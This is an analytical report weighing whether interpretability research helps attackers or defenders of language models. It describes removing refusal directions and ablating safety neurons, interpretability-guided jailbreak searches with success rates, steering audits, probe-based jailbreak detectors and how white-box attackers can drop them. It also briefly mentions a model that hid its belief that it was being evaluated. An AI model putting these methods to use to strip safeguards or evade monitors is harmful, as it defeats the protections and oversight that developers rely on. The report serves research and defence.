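# Do Attacks Guided by Interpretability Favor Attackers or Defenders over Time?

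## What the question means

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behavior by what happens inside it. An attack on an AI model is interpretability-guided if the attack's design depends on such an explanation. Suppose researchers publish the location of the part of a chat model that controls whether it refuses dangerous requests. The model's developer can reinforce that part or monitor it for signs of trouble, while someone who wants help with a dangerous request can try to disable it. The question is whether attackers or defenders benefit more from such findings, now and as the research accumulates.

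In this report, attackers are people who want a model to do something its developer trained it not to do. Defenders are the developers, along with the companies and agencies that run models and are responsible for the results. Some of the harms they are trying to prevent are serious. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices real help with biological weapons. Training a model to refuse is among the most basic safeguards.

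### Inside a model

A language model is a very long calculation. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers used in the calculation that stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the numbers that the calculation produces along the way, and they change with the model's input. For example, a unit might multiply its first incoming number by 2 and its second by −1, then add the results. Its weights are 2 and −1. Its activation is 4 when the incoming numbers are 3 and 2, and 0 when they are 1 and 2.

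A very small model might have only two activations at some point in its calculation. Suppose they average (4, 5) over many harmful requests and (1, 1) over many harmless ones. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). This arrow is a direction, meaning a pattern across activations that tracks one concept, in this case harmfulness. A request's score for how strongly it expresses the concept is 0.6 times its first activation plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4. Requests with activations (5, 3) and (1, 6) both score 5.4, although their individual activations are quite different. Real models have thousands of activations at each step, but the arithmetic is the same.

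A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as harmfulness, from activations. In the toy model, a probe could flag every request that scores above 3.9, halfway between the two averages. It would take almost no extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behavior changes.

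All of this requires white-box access, meaning the ability to read a model's weights and internal activity. Anyone can have this access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, run it and change it. Outsiders can only query a closed model through its owner's service, where they see text go in and text come out. They can still attempt a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks work against open-weight models as well, but a person who holds the weights can also alter the model.

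### The refusal direction

The best-known finding with uses for both attackers and defenders comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (weights). As in the toy example, they compared each model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests to get one direction per model. Suppressing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A direction that largely determines whether a chat model declines a request has since been known as a refusal direction.

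A test like this needs a control, because pushing a model's activations hard enough in any direction might disturb its behavior. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compared pushes along each model's own direction with pushes of the same size in random directions, across eight models. Pushing against a model's own direction lowered the study's measure of refusal by 0.09 to 0.28, and pushing along it raised the measure by 0.04 to 0.39. Random directions changed it by 0.02 at most. The effect also grew with the size of the push, as one would expect if the direction really affects refusal.

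It has become less clear since 2024 how much of refusal one direction captures. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched models from three families and found cones of directions in which every direction controls refusal. (In the toy model, a two-dimensional cone would be every arrow pointing between straight right and straight up.) They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They also found directions that each affect refusal but are independent in a strict sense, meaning that suppressing one doesn't change how strongly the other is expressed at any layer. In one small model, suppressing four or more of these together defeated refusal more often than suppressing the single direction from the 2024 work.

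A model's refusal is also distinct from its judgment that a request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that pushing a model along a harmfulness direction can make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing its judgment of harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, points out that a jailbreak may therefore suppress a model's refusal even when the model still registers the request as harmful.

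In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 kinds of refusal. These went beyond safety to include refusals of requests that were too vague to answer or that asked for things a model cannot do. Each kind had its own direction, and the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet pushing three models along any of the 11 directions had roughly the same effect. The models refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and mainly the style of the refusals differed. Suppression was less uniform, because removing the direction for safety refusals largely ended those refusals, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 percent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

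*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers some evidence about why refusal is so easy to remove. It followed one open-weight model, OLMo-3, through training. The model's representation of moral content formed early and survived later training nearly intact, whereas its refusal mechanism appeared only late and relied on a narrow signal of harm. Suppressing the refusal direction cut the model's refusal rate from 25 percent to zero and left its moral judgments about as good as before (0.73 against 0.75). The causal evidence comes from this model alone, and the other three in the study did not all fit the pattern. In GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning could produce or prevent a refusal.

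One direction is enough to change what many models do, even though it leaves much of how they refuse unexplained. An attacker only needs something that works and can do without a complete explanation, but a defender who protects one direction may find that refusal also depends on others.

### Why both sides want the same finding

An attacker who has a model's weights can use a refusal direction to alter them so that the model no longer refuses, and people already publish altered copies of open-weight models that don't refuse. A refusal direction can also guide attacks that use only text. Wollschläger and colleagues found ordinary inputs that suppressed one of their independent directions and jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time. Text attacks don't change the model's weights, so findings made on open-weight models might also matter for closed ones.

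Defenders have used the same knowledge to train and monitor models. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against itself so that it resists them. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a case in which developers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to resist suppression of its refusal direction, and the attack's success rate fell from 53 to 10 percent. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples the separate directions for harm and refusal, intended to make a model refuse when it detects harm.

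*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how defenders might watch for jailbreaks by tracing where refusal arises as a model works through a request. The refusal signal was strongest in the middle layers, just after the harmful word, and had weakened by the end of the request, where earlier methods usually looked for it. Certain jailbreaks suppress the late signal but not the early one. The paper's detector, which uses the early signal, caught more than 85 percent of one type of jailbreak and more than 97 percent of another, at a setting that wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious.

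Numbers like these depend on who is attacking. That comparison used standard jailbreaks, which nobody had designed to evade the new detector. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and redesigns the attack against it. Hu and colleagues analyzed adaptive attacks separately. For nearly every defense, testing against last year's attacks reveals much more about how well it works when it is released than about how well it will work a year later.

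Researchers in the field acknowledge that their work can help both attackers and defenders. Wollschläger and colleagues, for example, write that their work could help adversaries, but argue that it mainly helps defense because it concerns open models and requires white-box access. This argument is weaker than it looks, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, so the requirement protects only closed models. They may still be right that the gain in safety outweighs the risk, but that is a judgment about how the two compare, and evidence that the work can help both sides doesn't settle it.

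### What understanding adds to access

Much of the damage a person can do with a model's weights requires no interpretability. The person can train the model further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. They can also have a program search for inputs that the model won't refuse, using gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. Young points out that attackers had the first method before anyone had described a refusal direction, and Arditi and colleagues compared their own result with both methods.

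A successful interpretability-guided attack therefore proves little by itself. It has to be compared with an attack by someone who has the same access and budget but doesn't use interpretability. To take invented numbers, if the guided attack works on 80 percent of requests and the unguided one works on 75 percent, interpretability has added 5 percentage points, and access alone accounts for the other 75. If both work on 80 percent, but the guided attack costs 50 dollars and the unguided one 500, interpretability has cut the cost by 90 percent without raising the success rate. A study that reports only the guided attack's results cannot show whether interpretability helped the attacker.

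Young's own experiments come close to such a comparison. They cover five pairs of open-weight models, each an older and a newer release. Young removed refusal from all of them with several methods that estimate a refusal direction, and with a direct method that adjusts the weights toward the desired outcome without estimating one. Every method had the same nominal search budget. After the direction-based methods, the newer release kept between 1 percentage point less refusal than the older one and 37 points more. After the direct method, the range was from 26 points less to 34 more. The direct method lost less effectiveness than the others on the newer Gemma and OLMo models, and more on a newer Qwen model. Estimating the direction therefore gave no consistent advantage as models changed. The evidence is thin, because Young ran the direct method only once per model, and the comparison isn't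 clean, because the direct method was derived from the direction-based ones.

The same subtraction applies to defenders. An interpretability finding deserves credit only for the attacks that a detector built without it would miss. Hu and colleagues report such a comparison. On jailbreaks that supply the first words of a compliant answer for the model to continue, a detector based on gradients and another that measures how unnatural a text looks caught almost nothing, while theirs kept working. On that type of attack, at least, knowing where refusal arises seems to have helped the defender in a way that access to the model alone had not.

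### Four measures of advantage

The "offense-defense balance", a term from the study of war, is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it for armies as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. If a state has to spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

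Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote that example and find two hidden assumptions in it: that success is all or nothing, and that 6 million would be just enough to beat 2 million. They replace the fixed ratio with a function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after spending A against a defender who has spent D. One can then find the spending ratio needed for a given level of success, or the level of success that a given ratio brings. Either answer may change as both sides spend more, so a single balance may not hold at every level of spending.

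This way of thinking helps to separate four measures of attacks on AI models. Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which an attack works. Nearly every paper reports it, but usually without giving A and D, so readers can't tell whether a 60 percent rate took an afternoon's work or a year's. The cost of an attack is A alone, meaning the money, time and skill needed to reach a given success rate. The cost ratio compares A with what the defender must spend, and this ratio is the offense-defense balance itself. Harm done is the damage that successful attacks cause in the world.

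Harm needs its own measure because an attack can succeed without gaining the attacker much. Young cites an experiment in which an edit of this kind raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50, so the model complied far more often but was hardly more useful to an attacker. Total harm also depends on the number of attempts. If the success rate falls from 60 to 30 percent while attempts rise from 1,000 to 4,000, successful attacks double from 600 to 1,200. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) argues that any measurement of the balance in hacking has to include the value of an operation as well as its cost to both sides. The Belfer Center's summary describes this as comparing the attacker's benefit less cost with the defender's.

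The measures can also move in opposite directions. In the following invented case, attacks get dearer every year.

| Year | Cost of a successful attack | Cost of stopping it | Attacker's dollars per defender's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $2,000 | 5 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $15,000 | 2 |
| 3 | $60,000 | $75,000 | 0.8 |

Over three years, the cost of an attack rose sixfold while the cost of stopping it rose more than thirtyfold, so the ratio between them shifted steadily in attackers' favor. A developer who tracked only the cost of an attack would see it rising and conclude that the defenses were working.

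The second year of the table shows why "who is ahead" and "which way is the gap moving" need separate answers. Defenders are still ahead, since an attacker must spend two dollars for each dollar they spend, but their lead is shrinking. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes the same distinction by setting aside the old dispute over whether hacking favors the attacker and considering only how AI might shift the current balance. Whether a particular defender is safe also depends on how much it can spend relative to its attackers, so a ratio of 1 is not the threshold for safety. A company that can outspend its attackers a hundred to one may be safe at 0.8, while a volunteer project may be unable to protect itself at 5.

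Evidence about trends is scarcer than evidence about single attacks, and much of it bears on only one of the four measures. Young's comparison of older and newer models is one of the few direct tests of whether removing refusal is getting harder. It measures how much refusal remains after a fixed amount of searching, so it shows a trend in success rate. Young acknowledges that an attacker who searched for longer might get a different result. The comparison also doesn't account for what the developers of the newer models spent on safety training.

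## The case that attackers gain more

The worry that understanding how a model works would help attackers began before chatbots, with image classifiers. Researchers studied a network's features and then designed pictures by hand that fooled it.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, drew such a map for InceptionV1, a network that sorts photos into categories. They collected about a million activations, placed similar ones side by side and generated a picture of what the network responds to at each spot. They then compared the evidence the network uses for "grey whale" with that for "great white shark". One detector that counted toward "great white shark" seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. So they pasted a small baseball into a photo of a grey whale, and the network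 labeled the photo a great white shark.

Carter and colleagues tried ten patches of this kind on 1,000 photos each, and the network switched to the intended wrong answer about two times in five, a high rate for attacks that people thought up by looking at pictures. But they add that ordinary adversarial patches, which a program optimizes without any such insight, are "far more effective". The atlas was useful for discovering these particular confusions, which nobody had known to look for.

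Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a weakness that is easier to exploit in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Some of CLIP's neurons, the individual units of its network, respond to a concept whether it appears as a photo, a drawing or a written word. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons*, a summary of the work, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. By making this neuron fire, the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Even handwritten labels in a photo could often fool the model. The idea for the attack came from Alec Radford, who had developed CLIP and noticed that it was learning to read. Experts had to work out why the attack succeeds, but anyone with a pen and a camera can use it.

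Four arguments extend this worry to language models. The first is that safety behavior sits in a few components, so a map of it shows where to attack. The second is that understanding a model shortens an attacker's search. The third is that an attacker needs only one of the weaknesses, all of which a defender has to cover. The fourth is that the research community rewards attacks more than defenses. Few people who make these arguments think that interpretability harms security on balance. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, is typical. It warns that "understanding the model lets us derail it more effectively" but immediately adds that the same understanding may enable defenses.

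### A small target

Several studies suggest that refusal is concentrated in a small part of a model, so a map of it could help someone who wants to remove it. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites experiments in which removing 1 to 5 percent of a model's neurons badly weakened its safety training but left its general abilities mostly intact. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), also drawing on earlier work, puts the share of weights involved below 1 percent. Some of the underlying studies locate these weights in the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, and others in the attention layers, which carry information between words.

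*Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety* (2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that a model's safety is "a thin layer of paint" rather than a thick perimeter. Unit 42 traced the refusal template of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to 50 of its 350,208 feed-forward neurons. Switching those off changed the format of the model's replies on 80 percent of 520 harmful requests. Unit 42 concludes that companies also need filters outside the model, and recommends the ones that Palo Alto Networks sells.

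However, a reply can change format without becoming harmful. Liu, Li and Wu (2026) sorted the 520 replies by content in *Perturbation Probing*, the full paper behind the post. In 296 cases, the model dropped its stock refusal and warned instead that the request was illegal or unethical. Another 96 replies became vague. Only 3 complied, all with disclaimers, and the post omits this number. The model still gave warnings even when the researchers switched off 500 neurons. Liu and colleagues call their method "poorly suited as an attack tool" and recommend it for checking how fragile a model's refusals are.

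In the same paper, the intact model refused 14 of the requests that the researchers had used to find the neurons. The altered model complied with 12 of those 14, judging by the first 60 tokens (word fragments) of each reply. The paper's two attack success rates evidently measure very different things, since this result is hard to reconcile with 3 out of 520 unless the shorter test counts any reply that starts without a refusal as a success.

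Models also differ in how concentrated their refusals are. Liu and colleagues measured how much each model's preference for a refusing first word over a complying one fell when they switched off 50 neurons. It fell by 61 percent in Qwen3-4B, by 39 percent in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma-2-9B result doesn't prove that refusal is spread out in that model, since it may depend on components that the method doesn't examine. Liu and colleagues also cite work on Llama-2 in which switching off a single attention head (one of the units that carry information between words) raised attack success from 4 to 64 percent.

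This evidence has two limits. Anyone who can switch off neurons already has the weights and could retrain the model instead, and Liu and colleagues don't compare the two approaches. The concentration of refusal in a few neurons may also result from current training methods. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly locates the neurons on which refusal depends and suppresses them during training, so that other neurons must learn to produce refusals. *Addition by Subtraction* proposes something similar. If such training succeeds on large models, publishing the locations of these neurons might help attackers only until the next release, although copies of the older model would stay vulnerable.

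### A shorter search

Automated searches for jailbreaks usually ignore how a model works inside. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) guided the search with knowledge of how models internally separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They report success rates of 80 to 95 percent within minutes or seconds, where existing techniques often failed or took hours. Some attacks on the smallest Llama model took 14 seconds.

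Unlike most of this literature, their study compares a guided attack with an unguided one. The table gives success rates for harmful requests as written, a standard gradient-based search, and the version of the guided search that did best overall.

| Model | Requests as written | Unguided search | Guided search | Added by guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12% | 85% | 91% | 6 points |
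| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 53% | 84% | 31 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 6% | 88% | 82 points |

On the Llama models, the attack almost never worked without guidance and usually worked with it. Guidance made little difference on Qwen, because the unguided search was already succeeding. This is the best evidence for the claim that understanding helps attackers, and it is strong evidence for these four models. But the largest has 3 billion parameters, and the comparison covers a single unguided method. A better unguided attack would shrink the numbers in the last column. The 95 percent in the headline range comes from a different version of the guided search, which reached that rate on Qwen but only 40 to 54 percent on the other three models.

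Winninger and colleagues also tried targeting the individual attention heads that seemed responsible for refusal. This version used the most detailed understanding of the models and performed worst. Excluding Qwen, where targeting random heads worked about as well, its success rates were 14 to 34 percent, counting multiple attempts. The researchers call their way of targeting components naive, so a better design might work better. But the knowledge that has proved useful so far was fairly coarse, and much of it was public by 2024. If attackers benefit mainly from findings like that, further progress in interpretability may not help them much more. Young's comparison of older and newer models also suggests this, since estimating a refusal direction gave no consistent advantage over attacking the weights directly.

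If a rented graphics processor costs $2 an hour and guidance cuts a five-hour search to one minute, the attacker saves about $10 per successful input. That is a trivial amount for one answer, but it adds up to about $10,000 for a thousand. Guidance helps more in cases like the Llama models, where the unguided search might never have produced a result even with more hours.

However, the National Science Foundation workshop noted that it still takes "very expert humans" to analyze a system's weaknesses with interpretability. Attackers can reuse published work only to a limited extent. The inputs that Winninger and colleagues found transferred extremely poorly between models, so an attacker would have to repeat the search on each new model, which requires access to its weights. Getting past a refusal also did not always produce harmful output. In some configurations, the added text changed the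 meaning of the request, and a Llama model answered nearly all the requests about bombs with cake recipes.

### One weakness is enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that there are "a huge number of possible ways" to jailbreak a model, and that they can be found only by trial. He wants interpretability to let developers block jailbreaks systematically. Until it does, defenders seem likely to miss some weaknesses. Suppose a model has 100 independent weaknesses and its developer has a 99 percent chance of fixing each one. The chance of fixing all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so there is a 63 percent chance that at least one remains. The attacker still has to find it, and a map of the model would help with that.

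The result of the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the weaknesses are independent. If they share a cause, one repair could fix dozens of them, and an interpretability finding might reveal that cause. The calculation shows why patching jailbreaks one at a time is a losing strategy, but not whether developers have an alternative.

*Breaking Bad*, an audit of eight open-weight models by Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026), shows the problem on a small scale. It used two interpretability methods, universal steering and representation engineering. Both push a model's activations along a direction linked to a concept, but they find that direction differently. The researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests, and another model, Grok-4, judged whether the replies complied.

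| Model | Universal steering | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi4-3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi4-14B | 55% | 0% |

A developer who tested Phi4-14B with representation engineering alone would have seen every attack fail, but an attacker who switched to universal steering could have succeeded on 55 percent of the requests. The reverse holds for the smaller Phi model. When each model was attacked with the more effective method, seven of the eight complied with more than half of the requests.

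GPT-oss-120B is the exception, and the audit doesn't explain why. Size alone can't be the reason, because the larger Llama and Qwen models were more vulnerable than the smaller ones. As Agarwal and colleagues pushed harder on GPT-oss-120B, it went from refusing to producing gibberish, and their search found no point in between where it mostly complied. The zero result therefore means that two methods failed over the range tested. That is encouraging, but the same kind of evidence would have misled the developer of Phi4-14B.

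The audit has no unguided comparison, so it can't show how much of the 91 percent on Llama-3.3-70B comes from interpretability and how much from full access to the model.

The one-weakness argument also assumes that a single successful attack defeats the defender. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, reject that assumption for computer networks. They consider absolute security neither achievable nor economically sustainable, and want defenders to anticipate disruption, keep essential functions running during an attack, and recover. Once defenders can detect attacks in progress, the attacker has to get through every step unnoticed. If an attack takes five steps and the defender has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing each, the attacker completes all five unnoticed only 33 percent of the time.

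This is a good reply for a company that runs a model as a service and can watch how people use it. It does little for a downloaded model, because nobody is watching. Recovery also works only if the harm is reversible. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but a developer can't take back instructions for a weapon once someone has read them. Detection can fail too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, warns that attackers may learn to avoid the internal signals that a monitor relies on.

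### What research rewards

The remaining argument concerns researchers more than models. If it is easier to build a career on attacks, researchers will tend to turn each new finding about how models work into an attack first and a defense later, if at all. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that attacks are easier to publish across AI security. The one-weakness argument applies here too, because researchers can publish an attack by showing that one system fails under one set of conditions, but to publish a defense they have to show that a method holds up across models, data and attackers who adapt, without making the system slower or less useful. Zhang calls attack claims "existential" and defense claims implicitly "universal".

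Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of about 5 to 4. The ratio was about 2 to 1 at security conferences and close to even at general AI conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which publish a lot of interpretability research, had slightly more defense papers than attack papers. Four further surveys on language models list a total of 156 attack papers and 86 defense papers, though some papers may appear in more than one survey.

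The ratios depend heavily on which reviews one counts. A review of black-box attacks (attacks by people who can only query a model) cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, while a review of provable robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Of the 16 reviews, the one closest to everyday chatbot safety covers guardrails against jailbreaks and cites 58 defense papers and 35 attack papers. None of the counts separates interpretability-guided attacks from other attacks.

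Even a reliable count would be a poor guide to who benefits, because defenders also read attack papers and can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. Zhang replies that if the surplus of attacks were just a stage of exploration, it should have shrunk as the field matured, but it grew between 2017 and 2022. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that companies have reasons to keep their defenses private, so the published record may underrepresent defenses in daily use.

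Interpretability researchers have another motive for publishing attacks, because a working jailbreak gives them quick, measurable evidence that their explanation of a model is at least partly right. Winninger and colleagues present their attack partly as a practical use of interpretability, which has had few. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers weigh the possible harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behavior, and withhold some of them, but it opposes restricting interpretability research in general.

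If Zhang is right about incentives, the other three arguments lose some of their support. Part of Zhang's complaint is that researchers test attacks under favorable conditions, which makes threats look worse than they are. Much of the evidence for interpretability-guided attacks fits that description. The models are open and mostly small, studies often omit a comparison with unguided attacks, and the number of successes can depend on how much of a reply the researchers read. If a field rewards striking attacks, researchers will tend to publish results from the models and methods on which those attacks work, so figures like 91 percent probably overstate what an attacker should expect from a model chosen at random.

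## The case that defenders gain more

The phrase "defender's advantage" came to interpretability from research on pandemics. In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) observes that some research inherently favors one side. For example, better walls mostly help defenders, while better knowledge of what makes a virus dangerous mostly helps attackers. He mainly contrasts two ways of preparing for a pandemic. In gain-of-function research, scientists make a virus more dangerous to learn how to protect people from it. The virus then certainly exists, but the vaccine may never work, may fail against a slightly modified virus, or may reach people too late. A broad-spectrum vaccine protects against a whole family of viruses, such as all coronaviruses, and scientists can develop it without creating a deadly virus.

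Hobbhahn thinks that much of interpretability resembles the broad-spectrum vaccine. But he compares how much it helps alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) with how much it helps capabilities (making them more powerful), rather than how much it helps defenders and attackers. He worried that understanding neural networks might speed up AI progress. Removing refusal from a downloaded model makes it more dangerous but no more capable, so it would hardly count against interpretability in his comparison.

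Some of his reasons don't hold when the opponent is an attacker. He argues that a tool for understanding models helps alignment immediately, because developers can act on what they find, whereas a company that wants a stronger model still has to invent the improvement. Attackers can also act immediately, since anyone who can find a refusal direction in an open-weight model can also suppress it. He also values interpretability methods because they are general, as ideas that worked on image networks later worked on language models, but attackers benefit from that generality too.

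Other reasons are stronger. Developers can study a model during training, before outsiders can query it. Hobbhahn also considers interpretability close to necessary for alignment but optional for capabilities, where people can try things and keep what works. Attackers can likewise retrain a model or search for jailbreaks without understanding it. Yin, Han and Li (2026) argue in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that attackers can find jailbreaks by trial and error, while defenders lack insight into why they succeed. If attackers have a good substitute for understanding and defenders don't, defenders should gain more as understanding improves. This seems the best general reason to expect a defender's advantage, although trial and error is sometimes a poor substitute. In Winninger and colleagues' experiments, unguided search almost never worked on the Llama models.

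Hobbhahn cautions that the defender's advantage is clearest for general methods, and that understanding one specific phenomenon very well may offer almost none. The refusal direction is a specific phenomenon, so this caution applies to it. He suggests sharing results that seem risky with a select group instead of publishing them.

### From brain scans to monitors

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei hopes for a more ambitious tool, something like a brain scan for AI models that would reveal lying, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems and scan it again. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If that worked, defenders could find whole classes of weakness at once, while attackers still looked for them one at a time.

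The essay also shows how far off this was. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features (patterns in the activations that each track a concept) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would put the share found at 3 percent or less. An attacker needs only one weakness, so a map this incomplete helps attackers more than defenders.

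Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar pivot away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

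One reason for the change at Anthropic is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

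The team is mainly worried about misbehavior by the models themselves, such as hacking real systems and covering up forbidden actions, but the same tools can also be used against outsiders with jailbreaks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models to translate activations into ordinary text. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations pointed to cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

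Interpretability can also expose a defense that doesn't work. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relies on one of these methods needs to know this, although the finding is just as interesting to an attacker.

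### When refusal fails but the harm signal remains

The central technical argument for defenders is that a model's activations may still mark a request as harmful when a jailbreak stops the model from refusing. A probe can then catch the request, and the company can block the answer. Suppose 400 of 1,000 jailbreak attempts get past a model's refusal. A probe that catches 85 percent of those leaves 60. The attacker needs an input that gets past both the refusal and the probe and still produces a useful answer.

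In mid-2026, two studies tested whether the signal of harm persists. Yin, Han and Li examined jailbreaks that disguise a request by changing the prompt. They started with about 10,000 attempts on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. That left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. They measured how much each attention head in the early and middle layers contributed to the refusal direction on harmless, plainly harmful and disguised requests.

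When a request was disguised, about 20 heads in each model, most of them in early layers, contributed much less. Another 17 in Llama-3 and 19 in Llama-2, mainly in middle layers, contributed more. The words the attack added caused both changes, so the disguise strengthened part of the signal it was meant to weaken. The signal still weakened overall. By the paper's measure, disguised requests produced 56 percent as much activity in the middle layers as plain ones in Llama-2 and 72 percent as much in Llama-3.

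Yin and colleagues then built a detector that needs no training. It finds places in a model where harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activations, and combines the strongest readings. They tested it on ten existing datasets of harmful and harmless text, three of which focus on attacks. The table compares it with counting a model's own refusals as detections. Each score is an average across the datasets, and a perfect detector would score 1.

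| Model | Model's own refusals | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.514 | 0.816 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.470 | 0.847 |

The detector outperformed refusal overall in every model, often by a wide margin, though on Llama-2-7B it did slightly worse than the model's own refusals on two of the three attack datasets. WildGuard, a separate model trained to classify harmful text, scored 0.880 on the same datasets, and only the Llama-3-8B version of the detector beat it. Interpretability here mostly offers a detector that takes little compute and is, at best, about as good as a dedicated one.

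An attacker can use the same analysis to choose which heads to suppress. When Yin and colleagues suppressed eight of the vulnerable heads in Llama-3, the model complied with 95 percent of the harmful requests it had been refusing. Suppressing 21 random heads led it to comply with only 4 percent. The researchers reply that the experiment requires white-box access, and that defenders lack understanding while attackers already have plenty of jailbreaks. Like the similar argument by Wollschläger and colleagues, this reply is reassuring only for closed models, because anyone running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model has white-box access and can also leave out the detector.

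In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied a jailbreak that leaves the prompt unchanged and supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. In four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, it cut refusals of harmful requests to 5 percent or less. Kwon's probe still gave the requests that got through average scores of 0.91 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). In a 14-billion-parameter model, refusals fell from 100 to 15 percent, and the probe's average score was 0.96. Used as a monitor, the probe caught every harmful request with no false alarms.

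Kwon explains the perfect result by noting that a language model processes text in order, so words that come after the prompt can't change the activations already computed for it. The probe reads the activations at the prompt's last token and gets exactly the same numbers with or without the attack. The 100 percent is therefore its accuracy at telling plain harmful requests from clearly different harmless ones. A filter that reads only the text of the prompt would be equally immune. The guarantee disappears when a jailbreak rewrites the prompt, because the attack then changes what the probe reads.

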